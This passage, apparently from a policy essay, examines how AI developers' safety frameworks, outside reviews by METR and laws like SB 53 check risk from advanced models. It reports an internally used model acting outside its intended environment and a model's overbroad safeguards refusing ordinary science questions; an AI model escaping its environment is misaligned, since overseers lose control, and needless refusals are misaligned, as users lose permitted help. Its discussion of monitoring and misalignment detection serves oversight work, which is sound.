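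The duty to announce the change is valuable because OpenAI would breach its own policy if it weakened its safeguards quietly. The last condition, that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, is weaker than it sounds. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the condition, unless it judged that doing so would meaningfully increase the overall risk. If every careful developer had such a clause, the least careful developer with a dangerous model could lower the standard for all of them. Race models predict the same kind of decline, and companies have now written rules that allow it.

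OpenAI's later promise to limit the decline in monitorability has a different weakness. The company has not defined the limit, so outsiders can't tell when it has been reached.

### When a trigger is a matter of judgment

Even a numerical trigger can leave plenty of room for argument. One of Anthropic's current triggers for stricter measures is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, where automated research is a plausible cause. The company means by this that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before:

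yearly gain = usual yearly gain ^ acceleration

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 9², or 81-fold.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, whose central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. By the formula above, that would be a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and no existing test could reliably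 tell the two apart.

METR's own investigation estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Honest analysts could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

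Who decides matters a lot when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must approve any risk report in which the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing its risks with those from rivals. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives people outside management some say, though they rely heavily on information from the company.

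### What METR found

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's safety argument and add evidence of their own. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

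On October 20, METR published a review of a more important argument, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers had not intended. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's main claims: its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed throughout a model.

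In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

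If models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, that protection will disappear as they improve, and developers will have to rely on restrictions that reduce performance. A framework that tightens restrictions when risk rises will not work if the company can't tell when that happens.

The review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and METR calls the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. That is to the company's credit, though readers might not have learned of the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

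### Evaluators inside the companies

Both leading companies have now agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their organizations. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

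OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the agreements, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works on an agreed range of subjects and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such access could settle questions that outsiders can only guess at, such as whether Anthropic really delayed a training run, whether graders saw a model's reasoning, or how much better a rejected design would have been. Without it, anyone can still compare two versions of a published policy, and customers can measure how often a filter blocks them.

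Redactions can take away much of this benefit for everyone else. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy may well slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

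Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The last objection is the most serious, because METR's access depends on the goodwill of the company it examines, whereas a bank can't expel its examiners for writing an unwelcome report. The concern that social ties compromise METR's independence is also reasonable, but METR's reviews of Anthropic have been critical, which is some evidence against it.

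Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that an auditor needs a standard to check against, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. For now, embedded evaluators are probably much better at verifying facts, such as whether a company ran a promised test, than at verifying that a model is safe.

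### What the law requires

Laws can bind companies that have made no promises and stop other companies from withdrawing theirs. The two most relevant sets of rules are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. SB 53's main duties apply to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

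| Duty | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Follow it | Yes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yes, with fines possible under the AI Act |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
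| Hold back a model if its risk is unacceptable | No | Yes, by criteria the developer sets |

Neither requires a developer to accept a particular loss of performance. The EU code comes closest, because a company that finds a model's risk unacceptable must reduce the risk before going ahead, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model. But the company writes its own criteria for unacceptable risk, under the AI Office's supervision.

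SB 53 works mainly by making promises harder to break. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But a company that must follow whatever it publishes has a reason to publish less. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the state would presumably enforce that document rather than the more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin complained that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on the models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended this, too, as needed for flexibility.

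Incident reports could show when a safeguard has failed, but SB 53 covers only a narrow class of serious events, and the reports go to a state office instead of the public. Lawmakers who want to know more may have to ask the companies directly. In a letter to Amodei, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He also wrote that the company had not addressed his question about how often in the past year a model used internally had acted outside the environment it was supposed to stay in.

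Governments can still force a loss on a single company, as the United States did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and California did when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways. A general rule would impose the loss on every competitor at once. Amodei has proposed one, with speed limits on AI that improves itself and controls on the pace of the most advanced models. That would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, but only for companies within the law's jurisdiction.

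On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Shared disclosure rules would make it easier for companies whose own policies depend on what rivals do to see whether a rival was cutting safeguards. The compact is still a proposal, and nothing announced so far would require developers to give up performance.

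### A checklist for developers and outside judges

Until laws do more, whether a sacrifice lasts depends a lot on how the developer sets it up. Someone making or judging such a choice can work through these points in order.

1. Write down the reason before release. Anthropic's admission in June that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad is convincing because it came before most of the complaints.
2. Measure the loss, with and without the safeguard, on the work of the people who bear it. An overall index almost completely hid Fable 5's refusals on science questions.
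3. State what would end the restriction. OpenAI did this for voice copying when it named the safeguards that a wide release should have.
4. Name the person or group who decides. Accounts from inside Google differ on who approved the launch of Bard.
5. Check that the restriction works as intended. A small random check would almost certainly have caught Anthropic's largest accidental exposure of models' reasoning to grading.
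6. Keep a public record of every change. Anthropic's log of its scaling policy lets anyone question the timing of version 3.
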